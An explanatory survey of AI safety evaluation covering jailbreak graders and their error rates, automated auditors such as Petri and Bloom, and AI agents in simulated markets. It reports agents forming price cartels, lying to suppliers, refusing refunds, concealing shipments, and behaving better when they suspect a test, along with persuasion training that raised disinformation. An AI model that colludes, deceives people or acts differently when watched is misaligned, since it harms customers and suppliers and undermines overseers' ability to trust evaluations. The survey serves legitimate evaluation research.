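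The attack success rate depends on the attacker, the target and the grader together, so a fall from 20% to 10% between two versions of a model does not by itself show that the newer version is safer.

| Possible reason | What happened | What a check would find |
|---|---|---|
| Safer target | The new version resists old and new attacks | A freshly trained attacker also succeeds less often |
| Stale attacker | The new version resists only the attacks its developer knew about | A freshly trained attacker still succeeds 20% of the time |
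| Lenient grader | The new version is just as harmful, but the grader misses half the cases | People reading the answers still count 20% |

### When most flags are false

When each request gets one attempt, the reported success rate includes both the successes the grader catches and the failures it wrongly flags. The judge's acceptance rate in Zhou's arithmetic experiment similarly combined right and wrong answers. Suppose 2% of attempts truly succeed, and the grader catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 3% of the failed attempts. The reported rate is then 1.8% + 2.9% = 4.7%, and about 62% of the flags are false. The table applies the same grader to other true success rates.

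| True success rate | Reported rate | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20.4% | 12% |
| 2% | 4.7% | 62% |
| 0.2% | 3.2% | 94% |
| 0% | 3.0% | 100% |

A developer who cuts a model's true failure rate from 2% to 0.2% therefore sees the reported rate fall by only a third. Anyone who knows both error rates can calculate the true rate, but the result is sensitive to errors in those rates. If the false-flag rate were really 4%, a reported 4.7% would mean a true rate of about 0.9%.

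Repeated attempts increase the effect of the grader's errors. If the target never does anything harmful, the grader wrongly flags 3% of answers independently, and one flagged answer counts as a successful attack, then 50 attempts per request produce a measured attack success rate of 78%.

A grader can also be equally accurate on two models and still misrank them. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time on both models, and the grader judges 80% of each model's answers correctly. On model A, it labels 76% of the successful attacks and 16% of the failed ones as successes, so it reports a 46% success rate. On model B, it labels 90% and 30% as successes, so it reports 60%.

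### Do AI graders of harm agree with people?

Early graders often counted any answer that wasn't a refusal as a successful jailbreak, meaning that the prompt had got past the model's safeguards. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) showed how misleading this was. Five people rated how fully answers met a harmful request, and the researchers compared the median ratings of 1,361 answers with automated graders' scores, all on a scale from 0 to 1.

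| Grader | Average score minus human score | Correlation with people's ranking of 17 attack methods |
|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.48 | −0.39 |
| GPT-4 Judge | +0.21 | 0.16 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT, using a rubric | +0.01 | 0.85 |

The search for refusal phrases tended to give its highest rankings to the attack methods that people ranked lowest. Many of the answers it counted as successes were useless, partly because attacks that got past a model's safety training also tended to make the model less capable. StrongREJECT scores a refusal as zero and any other answer as the average of two ratings, one for how specific it is and one for how convincing it is.

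Choosing the wrong grader can still reverse a result. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight kinds of attack on three open-weight models. One kind ranked first, at 96.0%, when graded by a search for refusal phrases, but last, at 2.7%, when graded by an AI using StrongREJECT's criteria. The researchers read 50 of the answers from one model and found that 31 only restated the request in English.

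Newer graders do better. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six of them on two sets of human-labelled answers. The best, JADES, breaks a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer on each. Its verdicts matched the human labels on 92.3% and 95.2% of answers, and it wrongly flagged 5.8% and 3.9% of the harmless ones. JADES's developers built one of the two sets, but JADES also came first on the other. Even so, if 2% of attempts succeeded, a grader that wrongly flagged 3.9% of the rest would raise nearly two false alarms for every real success.

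High accuracy can hide this problem. Another grader in Mu's test classified 85.5% of answers correctly, but only 64.7% of the answers it flagged were actually harmful, because most answers in that set were harmless.

Graders also miss harmful answers, and which ones they miss can depend on style. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that four safety graders missed between 2% and 50% of harmful answers. When another model rewrote the answers as stories, people's labels stayed the same, but the share missed by the HarmBench classifier rose from 12% to 36%, while Llama Guard's fell from 4% to 2%. So a new version of a model could be rated safer by one grader just because it writes differently.

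*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated graders with 6,642 human labels for answers from models under attack. On a balanced sample, where guessing would be right half the time, the HarmBench classifier correctly judged 45% of one model's answers to plain harmful requests and 58% of another's. For some kinds of request, the graders agreed with one another almost unanimously but were usually wrong.

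That study doesn't necessarily contradict the better results, because its annotators labelled only answers that another grader had already flagged. This left out the obvious refusals that every grader gets right. But an attack success rate counts only flagged answers as successes, so errors among them matter most.

Several smaller checks found good agreement. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), AI graders' scores for 80 samples correlated with people's at about 0.8, slightly better than people's scores correlated with one another. Other studies use kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

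kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If a grader and a person each call 87% of conversations harmful, they would agree about 77% of the time by chance, so 85% agreement gives a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of only 0.34. This is roughly what happened in *MHSafeEval* (2026), where the grader agreed with experts on mental-health conversations 78–87% of the time but kappa was 0.33–0.39. Kappa was 0.64 in *IndicSafe* (2026), which checked 3,000 responses across South Asian languages, and 0.86 in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), with one annotator and 185 responses.

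The measured rate of harmful answers also depends on how the grader's instructions are worded. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the same answers under 12 sets of instructions that all defined harm the same way. DeepSeek V3's rate of harmful answers ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. DeepSeek V3 ranked as the least safe of six models every time, but the order of the models in the middle changed. The wording affected the results most for copyright and not at all for harassment.

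*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI judges and also found that their consistency depended on the kind of harm. They were more consistent about violence than about advice in regulated fields such as finance. Unlike the other judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most of that advice unsafe, on the ground that a model shouldn't give it at all. Neither study had human labels, so they show that graders disagree but not which ones are right.

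### Why attackers repeat themselves

An attacker trained on a grader's scores earns as much for repeating a successful kind of attack as for finding a new one. Suppose one approach works on 30% of attempts and nine others work on 10% each. The attacker will probably end up using the 30% approach almost every time. If the developer then blocks that approach, the attack success rate drops to nearly zero until someone retrains the attacker, even though the other nine weaknesses remain.

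A diversity reward also pays the attacker for trying something new, for example

reward = grader's score + w × distance from earlier attempts

where w sets how much novelty counts. J-Zero does something similar when it deducts reward for near-duplicate tasks. If w is too small, the attacker still repeats itself, and if w is too large, it earns most of its reward from odd requests that reveal nothing. Variety also doesn't correct the grader, because an attacker can find many different ways to trigger false flags.

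*A Coin Flip for Safety* shows how much an attack's reported success can depend on the grader's errors. People's ratings of harm stayed roughly level as the attacks went through more rounds of optimization. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest rate after a correction for answers the grader had wrongly flagged as harmful. That attack generates many answers and keeps the one a grader rates most harmful, so the grader has many chances to make a mistake. The study recommends collecting several flagged answers for each request instead of stopping at the first.

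### AI auditors

Unlike single requests, AI auditors like Petri can show how a model behaves over a long task, such as managing a company's email, because they simulate the whole setting. In Petri's first public test, Anthropic ran 14 models through 111 scenarios, and a judge scored each transcript on traits such as deception and flattery.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) used 181 scenarios, two auditor models and three judges from different companies, producing 1,086 sets of scores per target. The scores run from 0 to 1 and depend on how many scenarios give a model the chance to misbehave. They are therefore meaningful mainly in comparison with other models' scores, and a deception score of 0.1 doesn't mean that a model deceives one user in ten.

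Petri searches widely for problems, while Bloom, which Anthropic released in December 2025, measures how often one chosen behaviour occurs. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe four stages:

1. A model studies a description of the behaviour and any examples.
2. It writes scenarios that might bring the behaviour out.
3. An auditor acts out each scenario with the target.
4. A judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears.

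The main result is the share of transcripts that score 7 or more. A researcher can set how varied the scenarios are. At a setting of 0.2, for example, 50 tests consist of ten scenarios and four variations on each.

Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest to the human scores, with a rank correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. These two models had an advantage because the team had refined the judge's instructions by studying the mistakes they made.

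The team also used hidden instructions to give models ten quirks, then checked whether Bloom could tell these models from the ordinary versions. It succeeded for nine of the quirks. The tenth was self-promotion, and the transcripts showed that the ordinary model promoted itself just as much. This is stronger evidence than agreement between judges, because the researchers knew which models had the quirks.

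The choice of auditor greatly affected the scores. For one quirk, a tendency to become more and more peppy, the altered and ordinary models' scores differed by about 1 point when GPT-5 was the auditor, compared with about 6 points for other auditors. A low score may therefore mean that the auditor failed to elicit the behaviour. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) found that the material given to an auditor can also affect what it elicits.

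### When the model notices the test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. If a model misbehaves in 5% of ordinary tasks but recognises 60% of audits and behaves perfectly in those, the audits will show a misbehaviour rate of 2%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest overall score for misaligned behaviour in Petri's first test, but Anthropic noted that the model's tendency to speculate about being tested complicated the comparison.

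Petri 2.0 added a filter that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages, and Anthropic also edited the scenarios to make them more realistic. Together, these changes led to a median drop of 47.3% in how often Claude models said they were being tested. Rates of misbehaviour stayed broadly similar for most models. Several models took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative, but that didn't mean they were behaving better. Anthropic's researchers read the transcripts and found that the likely reason was that the opportunities to misbehave had become so subtle that some models missed them.

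In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) measured how often an audit transcript seemed more realistic than a real one, which would be 50% of the time if the two were indistinguishable. Giving the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code raised the figure from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate at which models cheated on coding tasks didn't change significantly. This suggests that awareness of the test may have little effect on that kind of cheating. However, the audits were still fairly easy to tell from real work, and models may notice a test without saying so.

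Later tools make audits more like real use. Petri 3.0, released in May 2026 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*), has an add-on called Dish that can run the target with its real system prompt and surrounding software. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), repeatedly criticising and revising the auditor's messages raised the realism figure for Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 10% to 26%. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) starts from a real coding session and has the target continue it, so the auditor doesn't have to invent the whole setting.

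### What people and automated testers each find

The clearest advantage of automated testers is that they can try many variations. In tests run with Petri, some models acting as agents inside fictional companies tried to report wrongdoing to outsiders. Anthropic then tested seven models, changing one feature of the scenario at a time. Models reported less when their instructions gave them less freedom to act. They also sometimes reported plainly harmless acts as wrongdoing, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. A person could run the same tests by hand, but would have to build each setting and read every transcript.

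A large number of tests doesn't guarantee good coverage. Souly and colleagues found that 24 of the 520 AI-written requests in AdvBench, a popular test set, requested instructions for the same kind of weapon. Other AI-written requests were impossible to answer or not forbidden. Human-written sets also had faults. One included a request for classified information that a model shouldn't have.

People are better able to notice that a test measures the wrong thing. Chouldechova and colleagues read ten supposedly forbidden requests about political activities and judged that answering only one of them would clearly break OpenAI's policy. Reading transcripts also explained Bloom's one apparent failure and Petri's misleading drop in initiative. For this reason, Anthropic recommends combining the scores with careful reading.

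None of these projects had people and an AI auditor independently test the same model and counted what each found, so they don't show which covers more. People and AI auditors can both miss behaviour that appears only in situations nobody thought to set up, and results from Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, sometimes differ from those of developers' own audits.

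## What do AI agents do when they compete for customers?

In an audit, a judge model looks for bad behaviour, whereas the winner in a market is decided by customers, who may see little more than an advert and a price. A seller can win them over with a better or cheaper product, a more appealing description, or a lie, and its sales figures don't show which it used. Researchers have tested which of these methods AI agents choose, mostly in simulations where the buyers are AI agents or programmed customers.

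### Training a model to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write three kinds of message: sales pitches based on Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements based on politicians' biographies, and social media posts based on news articles. In each case, the instructions told the model to stay faithful to its source. Training went like this:

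1. The model writes two messages from the same source.
2. GPT-4o-mini plays 20 people with different personalities, one of them Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each comments on the two messages and chooses one.
3. Training makes the majority's choice more likely.

This method is called rejection fine-tuning. The second method, text feedback, also trains the model to predict what each of the 20 people wrote about the messages. El and Zou then had the trained and untrained models compete on 1,024 new sources per task and used GPT-4o to check the messages for misleading or harmful content. The table gives the results for text feedback.

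| Task | Model | Wins against its untrained version | Misleading messages before | Misleading messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

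"Misleading" means something different in the sales task than in the other two. In the sales task, GPT-4o looked for unfair or deceptive practices, such as one trained model's claim that a watch case was silicone when the product description gave no material. In the election and social media tasks, it looked for any figure that wasn't in the source, which El and Zou call disinformation. For example, one post said a bombing had killed 80 people when the article said at least 78.

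The share of campaign statements with populist language, such as "take back", also rose, from 26.69% to 29.87% for Qwen and from 23.02% to 24.97% for Llama. The share of posts encouraging unsafe behaviour rose from 1.60% to 1.86% for Qwen and from 0.98% to 1.37% for Llama.

### How strong is the evidence?

The paper's abstract pairs each gain with a rise in harm, but two of the three pairings mix results from different training runs. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The sales increase came from training Llama with rejection fine-tuning, which raised deceptive marketing by only 5.7%, while the 14.0% rise came from text feedback. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's 4.9% gain in votes with Qwen's 22.3% rise in disinformation and 12.5% rise in populism. Llama's own figures for that run were 26.2% and 8.5%, so the pairing understates the rise in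 disinformation and overstates the rise in populism. Only the social media figures come from a single training run. The abstract that El and Zou presented at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, keeps all three pairings.

The percentages also make small changes look large. Rejection fine-tuning raised Qwen's rate of misrepresentation in sales by 57%, but this was an increase from about 9 pitches in 1,024 to about 15, which could easily be due to chance. It raised Qwen's win rate by only a small amount, less than a tenth of a percentage point. The 189% rise in Qwen's social media disinformation is much less likely to be due to chance, because posts with invented figures rose from about 17 to 49.

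The misleading content that GPT-4o found can't explain most of the extra wins. Llama's win rate in sales rose by 5.9 points with text feedback, while the share of misleading pitches rose by 0.3 points. Even if each additional misleading pitch turned a loss into a win, the other 5.6 points would need another cause, such as livelier writing or exaggerations too mild for GPT-4o to flag.

El and Zou labelled 100 messages by hand and agreed fairly well with GPT-4o, matching its verdicts on 88. But they labelled only about ten unflagged messages for each check, too few to measure a low error rate. If GPT-4o wrongly flagged just 1% of honest pitches, that would account for all the misrepresentation it found in the untrained Qwen's pitches. A constant error rate wouldn't produce an increase after training, but a change in writing style might make false flags more common.

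The pattern was weaker with a different audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with 20 people described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models again won more often, but harmful content increased in only 13 of 20 combinations of model, method and check, compared with 18 of 20 for the first audience. Populism and misrepresentation still rose consistently. Disinformation in elections didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. El and Zou conclude that the strength of the effect depends on the audience and the kind of harm.

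They also tested some of the sales pitches on people. Thirty-eight participants recruited online compared pitches from Llama before and after training with text feedback, and chose the trained model's in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%. The simulated audience had predicted 55.9%. So training made the pitches more persuasive to people too, at least when the pitches were their only information. The test didn't measure whether buyers would have been happy with what they bought. El and Zou note that real users can draw on outside knowledge and punish invented facts, which might reduce the harm.

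The experiment is evidence of alignment drift in some cases, most clearly in Qwen's social media posts, but not that winning customers generally makes models dishonest. It compared the trained models only with untrained ones. A control model trained on randomly chosen messages would have shown how much of the change came from the audience's preferences and how much from further training of any kind.

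### A vending machine and a bank balance

An agent has many more ways to misbehave when it runs a business than when it writes one pitch. In *Vending-Bench 2*, the AI safety testing company Andon Labs has a model run a simulated vending machine business in San Francisco for a year, starting with $500. The model finds wholesalers online, orders by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Some suppliers overcharge or switch the terms of a deal, deliveries arrive late, and customers ask for refunds. Sales depend on price, weather, season and day of the week. Andon Labs tells the model that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" at the end.

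In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run vending machines at the same location. They can email and trade with one another, but each is scored on its own balance. The balance is partly a relative score, because a model earns less when a rival undercuts it. Customers' welfare doesn't count toward the score, so a model that refuses a deserved refund ends the year with more money.

Andon Labs doesn't train models on the results, so its tests can show what a model does when told to pursue profit, but not whether pursuing profit changed the model.

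### From cartels to fake quotes

In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 averaged $8,018 when running a vending machine alone, beating the previous record of $5,478, according to Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026). In the Arena, where it competed with other models, it organized a price cartel with rivals including GPT-5.2. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that the price of bottled water rose to $3 and that Claude praised its own "pricing coordination". Inc. reports that Claude also told a supplier that other distributors had quoted much lower prices, which Andon Labs said it had made up.

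In May, Opus 4.8 behaved better than recent Claude models. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no cases of it lying about refunds or using supplies to control a rival's prices, both of which the company had seen in those models. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often. In one case it agreed to a rival's proposal and raised the price of its main drinks by about 34%. When it turned down such offers, it usually seemed worried about punishment, whereas the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5 had given ethical reasons.

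Opus 4.8 also made much less money than Opus 4.7, but mostly for reasons unrelated to honesty. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". It left its machine mostly empty and charged well above its competitors' price for a Coke even after sales had stopped. Anthropic had separately found Opus 4.8 somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several tests of agents, including tests of resistance to hidden instructions. Honesty may still have lost it some money in negotiations, where Opus 4.7 got suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted.

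In June, Claude Fable 5 went back to colluding. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reports that it was the only model to propose price-fixing in five Arena runs. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. In a separate set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a gap at least that large would still occur about one time in ten. Fable 5 had more chances to collude because it sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, but its emails were also more than twice as likely to coordinate prices.

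Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", then proposed it later in the same run as "market stabilization". Andon Labs also tried to get it to commit insurance fraud, but it refused. The company speculates that the model avoids misconduct that is easy to detect rather than misconduct that does the most harm, but warns against reading too much into one test. Despite colluding, Fable 5 finished behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8.

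Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that in July, Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 began coordinating prices once they learned that their vending machines would compete on the same busy street. All three were buying drinks at $1.50. Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15, the others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14 (TechCrunch, quoted in Reece, 2026).

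A single cent can matter this much because Arena customers almost always choose the cheapest option. Suppose they want 300 bottles. If all three sellers charge $2.15 and split the sales, each makes a profit of 100 × $0.65 = $65. If one charges $2.14 and sells all 300, it makes $192. The customers save only a cent a bottle unless the other sellers respond with deeper cuts. Opus 5 itself proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. *Una IA gestionó un negocio sin supervisión humana y eligió mentir, amenazar* (Miranda, 2026) also describes it lying to suppliers and betraying other agents.

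The three models that Andon Labs tested in September didn't collude, but they all deceived their suppliers. In *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the company reports on six solo runs per model and four Arena games between them. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. In one run, it told a new supplier that it paid $1.00 for a soda. It was actually paying $1.35, and its current supplier had refused to lower the price to $1.00. The new supplier matched the false price. In another run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had really paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as its previous distributor's rates.

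GPT-6 Sol lied to suppliers too, kept goods it had never paid for, and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments in its notes and refused most refunds. Andon Labs excluded most honest mistakes by counting a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was working from, or if the model's reasoning showed that it had made the number up.

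### Does profit require misconduct?

The most profitable model in these tests was GPT-6 Astra, which Andon Labs says never lied.

| Model | Average balance when running alone | Conduct that Andon Labs reported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, but didn't collude |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined cartels in every Arena game |
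| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Formed cartels and deceived others |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, but didn't collude |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, but didn't collude |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Formed cartels and deceived others |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted real prices and never accepted price-fixing |

A model can therefore make the most money without lying, if it is good enough at the rest of the job. Lying can still help, though. Opus 5.5's false quote got it a lower price, and Astra might have earned even more if it had lied. The models differ in skill as well as honesty, so comparing their earnings can't show how much money honesty costs. A better test would run the same model many times with and without a rule against deception. Several of the gaps in average earnings are also small compared with the uncertainty in those averages, which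 is about $2,100 either way for Opus 5.

The simulation may also make dishonesty more profitable than it would be in a real business. It ends after a year, so a reputation for lying has little time to hurt profits. Real wholesalers can share information about a buyer, and customers who don't get a refund can complain to their bank.

The results don't show a steady decline in conduct across successive models. Among the Claude models, collusion became less common with Opus 4.8, returned with Fable 5 and Opus 5, and disappeared with Opus 5.5. OpenAI's models became more deceptive, as GPT-6 Sol lied to suppliers while the earlier GPT-5.5 and Astra did not. The Arena opponents also changed between tests, which may explain some of these differences.

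### Models that suspect a test

Many of the models knew or suspected that the business was simulated. Fable 5 thought it could reasonably skip a payment because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". A model that lies in a simulation may be treating it as a game, much as an honest person can bluff at poker. But a model that behaves well only towards people it believes are real is unsafe whenever it mistakes real people for simulated ones.

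Claude Fable 5.2, tested in November, recalled from a research paper how the benchmark calculates sales, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). It took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and a customer's complaint for an exam question, and suspected that its trading partners were fake. It was partly right, since Andon Labs says that suppliers may cheat or go out of business. But Fable 5.2 also traded timidly, haggling weakly and placing orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, and it ranked 12th.

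Models can also behave better when they suspect they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment, which it describes as very tentative, in which models were given a task with a tempting shortcut. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began by stating that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference to Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. A simulated shop could therefore make a model look more dishonest than it would be in a real one if the model thinks nobody can get hurt, or more honest if it thinks someone is watching.

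Real trade avoids this problem but has produced little data so far. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI systems invent their own businesses and compete for real profits. The page listed 15 businesses, which had made 12 sales in total and were all losing money.

### When an AI does the shopping

Customers in Vending-Bench follow a formula, but in Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace, AI assistants buy for people and AI service agents sell for businesses. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) filled the market with invented customers and either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses. A typical restaurant customer wants a particular dish, outdoor seating and live music. The assistant searches for restaurants, asks them questions, receives offers and pays for one.

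Because the researchers wrote down what each customer wanted, they could calculate how well the assistant had served them:

utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 if it doesn't. Value is twice the average price of the items the customer wants. If those items usually cost $20, a complete order for $18 leaves the customer $40 − $18 = $22 better off, while a $15 order from a restaurant without the required outdoor seating leaves them $15 worse off. This is harsher than real life, where the customer would still get some value from eating indoors. Consumer welfare is the sum over all purchases. It is an anchored score because an assistant can't raise it by impressing another AI. It doesn't count the businesses' profits or effects on anyone else.

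When each assistant received the three businesses that best matched the request from an ideal search, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest possible welfare. They did better than choosing at random among businesses that met all the requirements, because they also found good prices. Leading models did worse with an ordinary text search, where they had to write queries and sort through pages of results. They still did better than choosing the cheapest business that had the right menu, without knowing its other features, which is roughly what a hurried person might do.

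The assistants did worse when they had more businesses to choose from. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, consumer welfare fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on a minimal reasoning setting, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses no matter how many the search returned. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but that didn't improve its results.

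This may be partly because the assistants tended to accept the first offer they received. Bansal and colleagues found this bias in every model and estimated that a fast response had a 10- to 30-fold advantage over a better offer. At odds of 10 to 1, the first of two offers would win 91% of the time. AI judges also tend to favour the first answer they see, but in Awuni's experiment the odds were only about 3.5 to 1.

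A restaurant with such buyers gains more from a faster agent than from better food or lower prices. If its developers train the selling agent on completed sales, the agent will learn to make an offer before asking what the customer needs. Sales would rise without benefiting the customer, so the agent's alignment would drift even if it never lied. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the trouble with long lists comes partly from the design of their market, so a marketplace might reduce the bias by holding back all offers until a fixed time. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may wait for more offers before choosing.

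Selling agents could also learn to write in the style AI buyers prefer. The models that Laurito and colleagues tested already favoured products with AI-written descriptions far more than people did. El and Zou point out that if AI assistants do the buying, a seller trained against simulated customers is being trained against the real ones. Their human test would then be much less relevant, since a pitch would only have to persuade the assistant.

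These studies mostly score one agent or one purchase at a time, but many agents reacting to one another can cause problems that don't show up in any single purchase. Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) warn in *Agent Bazaar* that agents' collective behaviour can make markets more volatile. Anthropic's Project Deal, with only 69 people, was too small to test for this.

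## Do AI agents that set prices collude?

The agents that formed cartels in Vending-Bench did so by email. But sellers can also keep prices high without exchanging messages, because each can see what the others charge. Economists study this in a simulated market where two firms sell similar products and a program sets each firm's price. The programs set their prices at the same time, receive the results, and repeat this for hundreds of rounds, with no other way to communicate.

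Each unit costs $1 to make. A customer can buy from either firm or buy nothing. Out of 100 customers, the number who choose firm 1 is

100 × exp((2 − p₁) ÷ 0.25) ÷ [exp((2 − p₁) ÷ 0.25) + exp((2 − p₂) ÷ 0.25) + 1]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, derives two benchmarks from this formula. At the competitive price, about $1.47, neither firm can earn more by changing its own price alone. The monopoly price, about $1.93, is what a single owner of both firms would charge. The table adds buyers' surplus, the total that customers gain from being able to buy, calculated with the formula in Lee (2026), *Who Leads and Who Collects*.

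| Price at both firms | Customers who buy | Firms' joint profit | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.47 (competitive) | 94 | $44.60 | $71.50 |
| $1.80 | 82 | $65.30 | $42.40 |
| $1.93 (monopoly) | 73 | $67.50 | $32.70 |
| $2.35 | 33 | $44.60 | $10.00 |

At a price of $1.80, buyers are about $29 worse off than under competition. The firms gain about $21 of this, and the other $8 is lost because some customers stop buying. At $2.35, the firms earn only what they would earn under competition, yet buyers have lost 86% of their surplus, so an investigator who looked only at profits would miss the harm.

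High prices are hard to sustain, though. If both firms charge $1.93, each makes about $33.70. If one cuts its price to $1.66, it makes $41.20 and its rival makes $20.00, so each has a reason to cut first. In theory, high prices can last if both firms expect a price cut now to lead to lower prices later.

### Simple programs and petrol stations

In 2020, Calvano and colleagues tested this market with Q-learning, a simple kind of trial-and-error program. The program estimates how much each possible price will earn in the long run, given the two prices from the previous round. It usually picks the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tries a random one, and it adjusts its estimates after seeing the profit. The programs settled on prices above the competitive level, though nobody told them to cooperate. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer,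 2024) recounts that the programs responded to price cuts as if punishing them, by lowering their own prices and then returning them to normal over several rounds.

Sceptics had good reasons to doubt that this would matter in practice. The programs need a long and costly training period, and competitors can exploit them. Some researchers argued that prices were high because the programs experimented too little, not because they coordinated.

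The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations. Lee reports that Assad and colleagues (2024) found margins rose where two firms competed locally and both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. If the software simply set better prices, a lone adopter's margins should have risen too. The rise therefore probably came from how the two programs reacted to each other, though the margins alone can't show how this happened.

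### Language models that set prices

Fish and colleagues replaced Q-learning with OpenAI's GPT-4, which needed no training for the task. In each of 300 rounds, the model received up to 100 rounds of past prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. Its instructions were to maximize long-run profit. They didn't include the demand formula or mention collusion, retaliation, or the fact that the rival was also a program.

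The researchers compared two prompts that differed by only a few lines. The profit prompt instructed the model not to "take actions which undermine profitability". The sales prompt encouraged risky experiments and included the statement that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". In 21 runs with each, both prompts led to prices above the competitive level. The average price with the sales prompt was $1.69, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices. The profit prompt led to much higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price, and to joint profits close to the maximum. Models with the profit prompt also answered, when asked, that lower prices sell more, so the wording changed what they emphasized rather than the information they had.

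To find out why prices stayed high, the researchers searched 88,419 sentences from the models' plans. Only 239 mentioned price wars, nearly always as something to avoid. The researchers then rewound the simulations, replaced a model's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and had it set its price again. This raised prices by about 4 cents on average. Sentences about undercutting the rival lowered prices by about the same amount. The plans therefore influenced prices, but 4 cents is less than a tenth of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices.

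Prices also stayed high when Fish and colleagues added random changes in demand, gave one firm a better product, or switched to the newer GPT-5.2. But when Garra repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, prices exceeded the competitive level in 76% of runs with the profit prompt and only 29% with the sales prompt.

### Is it collusion if nobody agreed?

Fish and colleagues define algorithmic collusion broadly, as any above-competitive result that learning programs produce without a person designing it. A stricter definition would require sellers to keep prices high because they expect rivals to punish a price cut.

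By that stricter definition, the evidence for language models is mixed. With the profit prompt, when one seller cut its price by 10 cents, the other typically cut its own by about 1 cent in the next round. If the same estimates applied to a large and lasting cut, the rival would eventually match only about a fifth of it. A seller that went from $1.93 to $1.66 would then earn about $39 a round, up from $34, so such a mild punishment shouldn't deter it. But a large cut might provoke a stronger response than the small ones in the data.

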